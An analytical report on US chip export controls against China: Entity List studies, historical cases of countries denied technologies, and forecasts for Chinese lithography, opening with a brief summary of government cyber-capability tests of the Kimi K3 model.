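Among military uses of AI, a leading model matters most for cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint British and American government tests. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running its own code on the target. The best American models did so on about 20. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while the best American models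 reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a simulated network with no defenders and using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It could therefore probably break into a small, poorly defended network if someone gave it initial access. Attacking thousands of networks at once would take far more computing power than two servers, which are enough to hold the model.

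The controls can therefore limit China's cyber forces by delaying the models that Chinese companies train and by restricting how many copies the military can run. They are unlikely to stop a unit from obtaining four chips. Their military effect depends mostly on how much they slow companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models the military can use as soon as they are published.

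## What do statistical studies of export controls find?

Chinese companies that lose access to American technology sell less than similar companies that keep it, and they replace many of their American suppliers with Chinese ones within about three years. Economists disagree about whether these companies invent more. The studies measure revenue, research and patents, not chips, and most of their data predate the countrywide controls of October 2022.

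### Separating the controls from everything else

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how a restricted group of companies changed, then subtract the change in a similar group that kept its access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two groups had these average revenues:

| Group | Before the controls | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
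| Restricted companies | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Similar unrestricted companies | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| Estimated effect of the controls | | | −30 |

The restricted companies grew by 30 less than the other companies, and under this method that shortfall is the estimated effect of the controls. A simple before-and-after comparison would show no harm, because the restricted companies still grew.

This estimate is correct only if both groups would have grown equally without the controls. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened afterwards without them. If subsidies added 10 to the restricted companies' revenue, the controls alone reduced it by 40, and the estimate of 30 combines the effects of both governments' policies.

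### American suppliers and their Chinese customers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied American companies with Chinese customers that the US government had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. They compared 126 of these suppliers with other American exporters to China that were similar in size and in the same industry. Relative to this comparison group, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% in the three years after a customer was listed. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

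Suppliers' share prices reacted within days. They fell by an average of 2.5% more than the market's movements would predict, or $857 million in market value per company. Across the 156 suppliers with share-price data, the loss totals about $130 billion. This total reflects investors' expectations in the month after each announcement, so it may differ from the companies' eventual losses.

The suppliers also withdrew from Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared that those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than the comparison group did, and started about 40% fewer with new Chinese customers. (The paper reports a drop of 60% to 68% in new relationships, but its coefficients imply the smaller figure.) The paper found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers in the United States or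 allied countries.

Listed Chinese companies adjusted more easily. They gained 49% to 60% more new Chinese suppliers than other Chinese companies that bought from the United States, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose by 14% to 17% at companies from allied countries that already supplied them.

The evidence from the Chinese side is weaker. It rests on only 211 yearly observations of listed companies, and the comparison group is not matched by industry. If all Chinese electronics companies were switching to domestic suppliers, for example under government pressure, the estimated effect of the listings would wrongly include some of that switch. Counting suppliers also gives a new cable maker the same weight as a lost maker of inspection machines.

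In CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a critic of Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's authors, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. The critic also argues that effective controls must block foreign sellers too. Allied suppliers' gains suggest that earlier American controls often failed to do this.

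### How much the listed companies shrink

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate the largest losses, in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They compared the accounts of 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with those of unlisted companies between 2012 and 2024. After listing, revenue was an estimated 58% lower than it would have been otherwise, total assets 36% lower and employment 33% lower. The estimated revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, though only companies listed before 2020 had five years of data after listing.

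Measures of solvency did not change significantly, which suggests that the companies shrank without becoming more likely to fail. But the researchers included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excluded any that closed sooner.

Washington usually chose these companies to hold back China's military modernisation, and they were much larger than the average Chinese company in the data. The study tried to correct for this by giving more weight to unlisted companies that resembled the listed ones. The sample still represents the best-known targets poorly. The average listed company in it had revenue of about 700 million yuan and 637 employees before listing. Huawei's revenue is hundreds of billions of yuan, so including its full accounts would have raised the average to several billion.

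Some of the lost business probably stayed in China. A listed company could move orders to a newly registered affiliate, which would not show up in the data. Customers could also switch to an unlisted Chinese rival. In the invented example, suppose that 15 of the unrestricted companies' growth came from orders that the restricted companies lost. Without the controls, both groups would have reached 125. Their combined earnings would have been 250, the same as with the controls, yet the estimated loss is 30. Albertson and colleagues do not estimate the effect on the Chinese economy as a whole.

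With state support, companies can grow despite sanctions. Albertson and colleagues describe a study of Russian companies under sanctions after 2014. The companies imported less, but their revenue and capital rose. The Russian government had compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans, while other companies found it harder to borrow.

### More patents, but of what use?

The strongest evidence that controls encourage research comes from Liu and colleagues' study of a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. BIS had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18. Liu and colleagues compared companies that had imported the 59 controlled categories with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The two groups should be similar, since BIS had considered restricting both sets of products.

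Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90%. Total imports of these goods fell by 55%, so other countries replaced only part of the American supply. Between 2007 and 2013, the affected companies spent 49% more on research than expected from the comparison and applied for 41% more patents. Their sales were 3.4% lower.

The Chinese companies that supplied the controlled goods responded in a more focused way. Their patent applications for those technologies rose by 361%, although from a very low base of roughly two a year per hundred companies to nine. We would expect this if blocking exports creates domestic suppliers. But Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule, so they probably missed companies that had tried to make substitutes and given up.

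The comparison is also imperfect because BIS was more likely to drop a product if it had less military value or if other countries also sold it, and such products may have attracted less Chinese research anyway. After closer matching of individual companies, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. A third method gave similar but less certain estimates, partly because it used far fewer companies.

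Studies have reached different conclusions about how the Entity List affects patenting. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) found that American restrictions reduced the number and quality of targeted companies' patents, mainly because the companies worked less with American inventors. The effect was smaller for companies that already had many patents or worked close to the American frontier. Albertson and colleagues cite four other studies that found more research or patenting after companies were added to the list.

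Patent counts are a poor measure of technological progress. Chinese local governments long paid companies to file patents, so a company under political pressure to show progress could file more without making better products. Even a real invention may never reach a factory. SMEE's 90 nm lithography machine, for example, has had no known commercial sales.

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) summarises research on patents and business results together. It measures how connected the two countries' technologies were by comparing how often each country's patents cited the other's with how often they cited its own. On this measure, the two countries became steadily more connected after 2000, while China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009.

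In fields where the connection was weaker, publicly traded Chinese companies produced more patents but had lower profits, productivity and market value. The researchers call this "reinventing the wheel". A company that spends its research budget recreating an American component gets a patent, but no better component than it could previously have bought.

Han and colleagues found that American sanctions made the sanctioned companies, and those whose technology built on theirs, less profitable and less inventive. Companies in the fields that the sanctioned companies drew on became more productive and did more original research. That resembles the response of the domestic suppliers in 2007, but the study traced links between companies through patent citations, so the companies that benefited did not necessarily supply the ones that were harmed.

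An earlier version of the research, *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* (2022), found that the market value of companies in sanctioned sectors rose even though their patenting and efficiency fell. The researchers thought government support was the likely reason. They also found that when a field became less connected to American technology, China's dependence on that technology tended to increase two years later. Their explanation is that companies cut off from the frontier fall behind when a new generation of technology arrives, and then have to import it. Stricter controls would block those imports, so the pattern may not hold for advanced chips.

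### When China was the one restricting exports

In 2010 China cut its export quotas for rare earths by about 40%, and prices rose sharply. Manufacturers in Japan, Europe and the United States then faced a problem like the one American controls later created for Chinese companies.

In 2025, Laura Alfaro and colleagues studied the effects of China's restrictions on rare earth exports. According to a summary by Albertson and colleagues, industries outside China that relied heavily on rare earths innovated and exported more after the restrictions. Liu and colleagues report that the study also found that new sources of supply emerged. This evidence, from companies with no connection to Chinese industrial policy, supports the idea that users innovate when they are denied supplies.

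But the innovation did not end foreign dependence on China. China abolished the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Prices had already fallen back, and Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt that year. A decade later, Chinese export licensing could still halt production at foreign carmakers.

Chinese rare earths should have been easier to replace than lithography machines, because the refining methods were well known and the users included some of the world's most advanced manufacturers. Users benefited immediately from finding better ways to use the materials, but few companies built refineries that would lose money once Chinese supplies returned. Chinese toolmakers are better protected from returning competitors because Beijing requires factories to buy domestic machines.

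### A count of new listings

In September 2026, news outlets reported that American export controls had helped China remove bottlenecks in its supply chains. The claim comes from figures by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which analysed 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock market for technology companies, between 2022 and 2026. The South China Morning Post published the figures, and TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* repeated them.

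Around one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 worked on technologies where China depends on foreign suppliers, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of these 21 companies, 19 were closely tied to the semiconductor supply chain. On a broader definition, about 60% of new listings contributed to China's self-sufficiency, up from 41% in 2022.

These figures are good evidence that investors' money is moving towards substitutes, but much weaker evidence that the controls caused the shift, because there is no comparison group. Chinese regulators decide which companies may list and have favoured those working on strategic technologies, so the share could have risen even if the number of such companies had not. Most of the companies would also have been founded years before they listed, some of them before October 2022.

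A company can raise money by selling shares to work on a bottleneck and still fail to remove it. TechRadar goes further, suggesting that China may no longer need American hardware at all. That is hard to reconcile with Tencent's warning, two months later, that losing access to rented American chips would delay its next model.

### From five years to ten

Crosignani and colleagues followed companies for three years after a restriction, Albertson and colleagues for up to five, and Liu and colleagues for six. Studies this short could easily miss a later recovery. In the earlier example of a country cut off from imports, a five-year study would find a loss whether domestic industry closed the gap by 0.4 or 0.2 of a generation a year. After ten years, the faster industry would have made up the whole loss, but the slower one would not.

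The controls in these studies were also narrower than today's. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. Albertson and colleagues use accounts that run past October 2022, but they study the listing of companies, not controls on products such as AI chips and chipmaking machines.

Countrywide controls are harder to study because they leave no similar group of Chinese companies unaffected. The October 2022 rules, for example, covered every advanced chip factory in China at once. Researchers could instead compare the types of machine that foreign companies can no longer sell to China with those they still can. But China's purchasing rules would make the results harder to interpret, because those rules also cover many machines that the United States still allows.

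Averages also hide the problem that matters most in chipmaking, which is dependence on a few suppliers that can't be replaced. If a factory replaced 95 of its 100 foreign suppliers, a study that counted suppliers would show an almost complete switch. But if one of the remaining five made the factory's lithography machines, losing that supplier would still stop production.

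## What happened when other countries were denied a technology?

The statistical studies follow restricted companies for six years at most, but older cases of denial run for decades. The denied country found a substitute in all seven cases in the table, though this is partly because people remember the cases where that happened. The wait for a dependable supply ranged from about a year to more than 30 years.

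"Dependable volume" means enough reliable units to meet the country's main need, and in several rows this is a judgement. The distance from the frontier is the gap at the time the first substitute worked. For bombs and rocket engines, it is the number of years since the first American bomb or engine.

| Case | Denial | First working substitute | Dependable volume | Distance from the frontier | Remaining imports |
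|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers | 1949, with computers listed by 1958 | 1972 (first IBM-compatible model) | Late 1970s, though reliability stayed poor | About 7 years | Western chipmaking machines and some large computers |
| Britain's atomic bomb | 1946 | 1952 | Late 1950s | 7 years | American designs, by choice, from 1958 |
| China's atomic bomb | 1959–60 | 1964 | About 1970 | 19 years | None known |
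| Chinese fighter engines | 1989 | About 2010 | About 2021 | About 30 years | Advanced machine tools |
| India's cryogenic rocket engine | 1993 | 2014 | 2015–18 | 50 years | No complete engines since 2010 |
| Satellites for China | 1999 | 2005 (from Europe) | About 2008 | Little or none | Some American parts |
| Chinese supercomputer processors | 2015 | 2016 | 2016, for one machine | None on the standard speed test | Chipmaking machines, and Intel processors for other computers |

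### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members, eventually 17 countries, met in Paris to agree on lists of goods they would not sell.

Soviet engineers had designed capable computers since the early 1950s, but their many models could not run one another's programs. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of small and large machines that could all run the same software. In a 1966 report, the Moscow institute leading work on a planned Soviet family of computers considered IBM's design, according to the Russian Computer Museum. The Soviet government announced the project, called Ryad, in 1967 and apparently made its final decision to follow IBM in 1969. IBM's design had proved itself, and its customers had built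 up a huge stock of programs that Soviet users hoped to run.

The first Ryad computers went into production in 1972, about seven years after IBM's first deliveries. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes how hard it was to turn a known design into a working machine. For example, a computer's microcode breaks each instruction into steps that its circuits can carry out. IBM's microcode was practically useless on Soviet circuits, which ran at different speeds, so Soviet programmers had to write their own. Copying IBM's operating systems took the Soviets and their East European partners about as long as IBM had needed to write the originals.

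Soviet designers could also be misled by what they read. The circuit boards in their large ES-1050 computer had 12 layers, while American designers typically used no more than four for similar circuits. The Soviets had probably read enthusiastic Western articles about such boards and missed the later disappointment over their low yields. Some ES-1050s barely worked for long periods after installation.

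A country that waits for a finished foreign product before copying it will always lag by at least the time the copying takes:

lag = years before copying starts + years copying takes

The first Ryad computers appeared about seven years after the IBM machines they copied. IBM introduced its next family, the 370, in 1970 and 1971, and the Soviet copies were only entering production in 1980. The CIA expected the gap to keep widening, leaving Soviet users in the late 1980s with machines comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s.

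The Soviet economy also made poor use of the machines it had. Because Ryad production was late, Moscow kept making the obsolete Minsk-32, and output was due to reach 900 a year by 1975, according to an earlier CIA note. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, cites Soviet archives showing that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Even legal imports could go unused. Xerox sold the USSR 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, according to AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*.

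### How much did CoCom matter?

Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet lag the embargo caused. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but also call its results mixed. The economist Philip Hanson, who wrote an authoritative 1981 study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

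*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) places more of the blame on Soviet central planning. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and stopping to install a new process could make them miss the target. The paper argues that the Soviet Union bought or stole much of the technology it needed but could not absorb it or spread it through the economy.

American officials produced most of the estimates of how many years the United States led the Soviet Union, and they are hard to reconcile. Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and that Soviet acquisitions had cut it to four to six by the mid-1980s. The CIA had forecast a widening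 gap in general-purpose computers. Both trends are possible, since a country can have a few good chips for weapons without having millions for ordinary computers. But the Defense Department also wanted tighter controls, and evidence of successful theft helped its case.

In 1985 the CIA estimated that stolen Western technology could save the Soviet Union up to two years on a weapons project that was well advanced and up to five years on one at an early stage (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019, *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*). If so, a better-enforced embargo could have delayed some weapons by several years. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom's members approved thousands of exceptions to the embargo a year, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were stealing technology abroad.

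The effects of the embargo may be impossible to separate from those of Soviet policy. Cappiello argues in *Minding the Gap* that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet technology policy, and that together they widened the technological gap far more than anyone had expected. The Soviet decision to copy IBM could be an example. It gave Soviet users access to more software but tied their industry to a foreign company's designs.

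CoCom probably added a few years to a lag that Soviet planning would have produced anyway. China's own economic system does less to hold back its technology. Lind and Mastanduno point out that Chinese companies absorbed foreign solar technology so well that China now accounts for 80% of the world's solar cell exports. China also trades far more with the countries restricting it than the Soviet Union did. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* argues that limited trade between the blocs made the Cold War controls more effective.

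### China's bomb

In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and the data to make its own. In June 1959 Soviet leaders sent a letter saying they would not deliver them, and in the summer of 1960 they recalled all their experts from China, about 1,400 people across many industries. Chinese officials named the bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter.

When the Soviet experts left, China already had Soviet training and most of the equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. The plant pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, each of which slightly raised the share of the isotope needed for a bomb. A reactor to make plutonium, the other possible bomb material, was much further from completion, so China suspended work on it and concentrated its scarce engineers on Lanzhou. The plant produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964.

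China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the Soviet experts left. It tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, more than a year before France, which had exploded its first atomic bomb in 1960. Later American estimates put the Chinese stockpile at about 75 warheads by 1970.

This is the strongest example of a country succeeding quickly after losing foreign help, but that help had lasted about five years and included some of the hardest equipment to make. If the Soviet Union had refused to help in 1955, the test would have been much harder. China also paid for the programme during a famine, which shows how little cost mattered to its leaders.

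### India's rocket engine

India wanted a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, to launch heavy communications satellites. Hydrogen gives more thrust per kilogram than other common fuels, but it is liquid only below about −253 °C. The engine's pump has to spin at around 40,000 revolutions a minute with liquid hydrogen at one end and hot gas at the other.

In January 1991 the Russian agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. Washington objected that the deal broke an international agreement on missile technology, although the engines burned liquid hydrogen, which boils away too quickly to be practical for most missiles. The United States imposed sanctions in May 1992, and Russia cancelled the technology transfer in July 1993. Russia later agreed to sell India seven complete rocket stages instead. India launched six of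 them between 2001 and 2010.

Indian engineers began their own project in 1994. By the end of 2003 their engine had passed its main ground tests, and in November 2007 a complete stage ran on the ground for its full flight time. But on the engine's first launch, in April 2010, a hydrogen pump stopped just after the engine started, and the rocket fell into the sea. The first successful flight came in January 2014. The next five launches with that engine, through 2018, succeeded, but a launch in 2021 failed.

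The substitute therefore took about 20 years, half of them after the engine had worked on a test stand. India also had problems unrelated to the American sanctions. In late 1994 police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led the cryogenic project, on false spying charges that investigators dismissed two years later. The Russian stages let India keep launching satellites in the meantime, but they made the Indian engine less urgent.

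### Jet engines after 1989

China's difficulties with jet engines began well before the West stopped selling it arms. In 1975 Rolls-Royce agreed to let a Chinese factory make the Spey, an engine designed in the 1960s. The factory received machine tools and test equipment, and it sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training. But it planned to assemble only ten engines, since Chinese engineers expected to learn enough by taking a few apart. They kept Rolls-Royce's advisers out of the workshops and went to the advisers' hotels to ask questions.

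Cheung and colleagues report that the Chinese version of the Spey engine was certified in 2003 and entered serial production later that decade. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, dates the first fully Chinese production to 2013. Either way, China took about 30 years or more to absorb the engine, even though the seller was willing to explain it. People at the time had expected this to take about ten years.

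After the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the United States and European countries restricted arms sales to China. Britain interpreted the embargo loosely and kept exporting Spey engine parts for a time, but China turned mainly to Russia. A 1992 agreement led to China building the Su-27 fighter under license, with Russian engineers advising in Chinese factories. Imports of the Russian AL-31F engine rose from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011.

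China also used the Su-27's technology to develop the WS-10 engine, which went into regular service in Chinese fighters around 2010. *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026) reports that a version of the J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines made its public debut in 2021. Holderness and colleagues found that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones.

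A more powerful engine, the WS-15, has been in development since the 1990s. Engineers designed it to let the J-20 fly faster than sound for long periods without burning extra fuel in its exhaust. But *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the upgraded J-20s rehearsing for the Zhuhai airshow on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10 engines. Newdick thinks the WS-15 may have problems, or the air force may consider the latest WS-10 good enough. Chinese state television says another high-thrust engine shown at Zhuhai, the Tianshan, is already in service in advanced fighters (Liang, 2026, *China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards*), but this doesn't show how long the engine lasts.

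Holderness and colleagues found that China's jet engine makers still imported their most complex machine tools from countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy. More than 30 years after the embargo, China had not achieved technological independence in jet engines by the definition used for chips.

### Three faster substitutions

Britain lost access to American nuclear research when the McMahon Act of August 1946 banned sharing it, and tested its own bomb in October 1952. It could move quickly because British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first bombs, and several of them went on to lead the British project. Four weeks after the British test, the United States exploded a hydrogen device about 400 times as powerful. Britain tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957. Its success in developing these weapons without American help persuaded the United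 States to resume cooperation in 1958, and Britain then adopted American designs.

In April 2015 the US government refused to let Intel supply processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was almost three times as fast and used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. Fourteen months is too short to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it, and an earlier processor from the same family was already running a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. The ban therefore did not start China's work on these processors, though it may have brought that work more money and attention.

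Tianhe-2 later received Chinese accelerators while keeping its older Intel processors. The ban did not keep out new Intel chips. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst quoted by Lind and Mastanduno, calls the ban "completely ineffective" at stopping sales through shell companies.

For satellites, the substitute came from another country. Congress placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons in March 1999, after accusations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. The rules kept satellites with American parts off Chinese launchers. The French company Alcatel began selling a satellite it advertised as free of restricted American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in 2005. Some of these satellites turned out to contain American components. China also launched its own large communications satellite for Venezuela in 2008. American manufacturers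 blamed the rules for lost sales, although the end of the telecoms boom also hurt them. The United States relaxed the rules for most countries in 2014 but kept them for China.

### Failures that few people remember

These seven cases cannot show how often denial fails, because histories of denied technology tend to be about efforts that succeeded.

Libya, one of the missing cases, bought centrifuge parts and even a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 without having enriched uranium on any useful scale. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under American pressure, after foreign suppliers came under scrutiny. Both countries were much smaller than China and had less reason to continue, so these cases are not evidence that China will fail in chips, but they do show that denied countries do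 not always succeed.

Even the successes can mislead, because governments announce first tests and first flights, while outsiders usually learn years later whether a product is reliable. The date of the Indian engine's first success is known, but when it became reliable is debatable. In the fast cases, Britain and China also had a head start, because much of the knowledge, equipment or design work existed before the denial took effect.

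### Why some substitutes come sooner

The Soviet withdrawal of 1960 is an unusually good comparison because it affected two Chinese industries at once. China had a nuclear bomb four years later, but for decades its jet engine industry made only modest improvements to Soviet designs. Cheung and colleagues attribute part of the difference to nuclear weapons and missiles having first claim on money and talent. One jet engine received 150 million yuan over 20 years, about 5% of what a comparable Western programme cost. China's leaders now give chips the kind of priority the bomb once had, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

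A government that wants a few dozen bombs can pay almost any price for each. India needs only one or two of its cryogenic engines in a typical year. A few machines can also matter a great deal in military work. In the 1980s, milling machines from Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg helped the Soviet navy make much quieter submarine propellers. Advanced chips, by contrast, are needed in large numbers. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and its customers want more. Subsidies can cover the cost of chips that fail, but the factory still loses the scanner time spent printing them.

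AI chips lose value with age much faster than bombs or rocket engines do. China's first bomb was as destructive in 1964 as it would have been in 1945, and an old rocket engine can still put a satellite into orbit. But if performance doubles at the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data-centre chips, a design seven years behind the newest (the same lag as the first Ryad computers) would have about a thirtieth of its arithmetic speed and a quarter of its memory speed.

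Chipmaking machines are closer to a fixed target. An immersion scanner that matched ASML's 2015 model would let China replace imports it still uses today, even if ASML now sold better ones. China can therefore get closer to independence at a given node while falling further behind in the most advanced chips.

The Spey case shows that blueprints, machine tools and short training courses can leave out much of what a factory's staff need to know. Britain's bomb project shows how much time experienced people can save. Advanced lithography and high-yield production depend heavily on such experience, which makes it less likely that China can quickly replace foreign technology. But China can recruit from foreign companies in a way the Soviet Union could not. Galeev and Sastry note that it has hired specialists from ASML and TSMC, and former ASML employees were essential to the Shenzhen EUV prototype.

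China got jet engines from Russia and satellites from Europe when the United States would not sell them. It has fewer alternative suppliers for advanced chipmaking machines, and none for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A second supplier reduces the immediate damage but can slow the development of a domestic substitute. Russian rocket stages probably had this effect in India, and Russian jet engines may have had it in China.

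The number of suppliers a product depends on also matters. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Imperial Germany could build a rival to Britain's Dreadnought battleship before the First World War, but China was still struggling to match American stealth fighters a century later. Since the paper's publication in 2019, China has put its own engines in its J-20 stealth fighter, so complexity delayed this substitution but did not prevent it. An EUV machine, which has thousands of specialised suppliers, is harder to reproduce than a bomb that depended mainly on one enrichment plant.

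Soviet computers rarely sold even in other Eastern Bloc countries, according to Galeev and Sastry, so their makers had few customers to learn from. Jet engine makers have a similar problem if they sell only to an air force. Rolls-Royce's civil engine business earned about two and a half times as much as its military one in 2021, and those civil sales help the company survive when military orders fall. Chinese engine makers missed out on sales for China's C919 airliner, which entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a French-American joint venture. Chinese chip companies are much better placed because they have one of the world's largest chip markets at home, and rules reserve part of it for them.

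Of the seven cases, Chinese jet engines are the closest match for advanced lithography. Both require rare manufacturing experience, and in both a working prototype can come years before reliable production. Replacing imported fighter engines took 30 years, but engine makers had less money and fewer commercial customers than Chinese toolmakers have now, so their history is better evidence of the difficulty than of how long chips will take.

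## When could China make advanced chips without foreign help?

China will probably make 7 nm chips in quantity on its own immersion machines in the mid-2030s, and 5 nm chips on its own EUV machines towards 2040. Most forecasts of success by 2030 refer to an easier milestone, such as an EUV machine that works in a laboratory.

The question covers four milestones. The first is commercial 7 nm production with Chinese immersion scanners, which would let SMIC expand its most advanced lines without Dutch machines. The second is commercial 5 nm production with Chinese EUV scanners, which would let SMIC make denser chips with far fewer passes. The third is an all-domestic supply chain, which also requires Chinese parts, photoresist, inspection machines and design software. China would be technologically independent only when it reached this third milestone. The fourth and hardest is output close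 to the world leader's in both quality and quantity.

### How long ASML took

ASML makes almost all the world's immersion scanners and every commercial EUV scanner, so forecasters measure China's progress against its history. ASML shipped its first DUV machine in 1991 and its first immersion scanner in 2004. It released the NXT:1950i in 2009 and the NXT:1980Di, which can print 7 nm chips, in 2015. TSMC began commercial 7 nm production on immersion scanners in 2018, 14 years after ASML shipped the first one.

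EUV lithography took 23 years to go from the start of commercial development to the production of 5 nm chips. An American consortium, EUV LLC, began commercial development in 1997, and ASML joined it in 1999. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), ASML had a working prototype in 2001. It shipped demonstration machines from 2006, and in February 2008 AMD and IBM announced a working test chip with one layer printed on such a machine. ASML's first full prototype came in 2010 and its first model for high-volume production in 2017. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020.

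Much of that time went into making working machines dependable. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in a March 2026 interview that EUV machines worked in the early 2010s but were too inaccurate and unreliable for a factory, and that they needed another five to seven years to reach mass production. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, optics, masks and vacuum system each took about ten years of research. China can work on all four at once, as ASML and its suppliers did, but the slowest will determine how long the work takes.

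### The base rates

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project used this history to calculate base rates, which are simple forecasts from past cases that analysts can then adjust using other evidence. It counts a milestone as reached only when factories use the machines for large-scale commercial production.

Its product method matches China's best machine to the most similar ASML machine. Yuliangsheng's 2025 immersion prototype resembles ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped the NXT:1980Di eight years after those machines, and TSMC started 7 nm production 11 years after them. Adding those periods to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. The Shenzhen EUV prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008, which came 14 or 12 years before 5 nm production. That puts Chinese EUV at that stage between 2037 and 2039.

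Its industry method compares how long each industry has been working on the technology. The world took 30 years to get from Nikon's first DUV research machine, in 1988, to 7 nm production. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Counting from ASML's first DUV machine, in 1991, the world took 27 years. Adding that to 2011, the year of SMEE's first comparable machine, gives 2038. For EUV, the method adds 23 years to either 2015, when Made in China 2025 set EUV as a goal, which gives 2038, or 2021, when Huawei took a central role, which gives 2044.

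### Testing the match

Apart from 2033, which marks the shipment of a suitable machine, all these dates fit one formula:

date = 2025 + (T − M)

T is the year TSMC reached the milestone, which was 2018 for 7 nm on immersion machines and 2020 for 5 nm on EUV machines. M is the earlier year that China's position in 2025 resembles. An error of one year in M makes the forecast wrong by one year.

The industry method's dates imply that China's immersion lithography in 2025 was level with ASML's in either 2011 or 2005. The 2011 comparison looks too generous, because ASML had been selling the NXT:1950i for two years by then, while SMIC had only begun testing a Chinese prototype in 2025. The 2005 comparison is more plausible, since that was a year after ASML's first immersion machine. The 2032 forecast, which relies on the 2011 comparison, therefore deserves less weight than the 2038 forecast.

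For EUV, the implied matches are 2007 and 2001. The Shenzhen prototype has produced light but no working chips, so it is less advanced than ASML's demonstration machines were in early 2008. It also depends on foreign parts. A match to 2004, the midpoint, would put commercial production in 2041.

According to Reuters, the government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The American test chip of 2008 came 12 years before 5 nm production. At that pace, a first Chinese chip in 2028 or 2030 would lead to commercial production in 2040 or 2042.

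A history of ASML also leaves out Nikon and Canon, which worked on EUV but never brought it to market. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that with a single precedent, the latest possible date should be "never". That is a fair criticism of the ranges, though China has more money and stronger reasons to persist than Nikon or Canon had.

### What other forecasters mean

In September 2026 the Swiss bank UBS forecast that China would reach high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years but was unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that the bank's analysts compared China's position with ASML's in 2004, based on patents for light sources and lasers.

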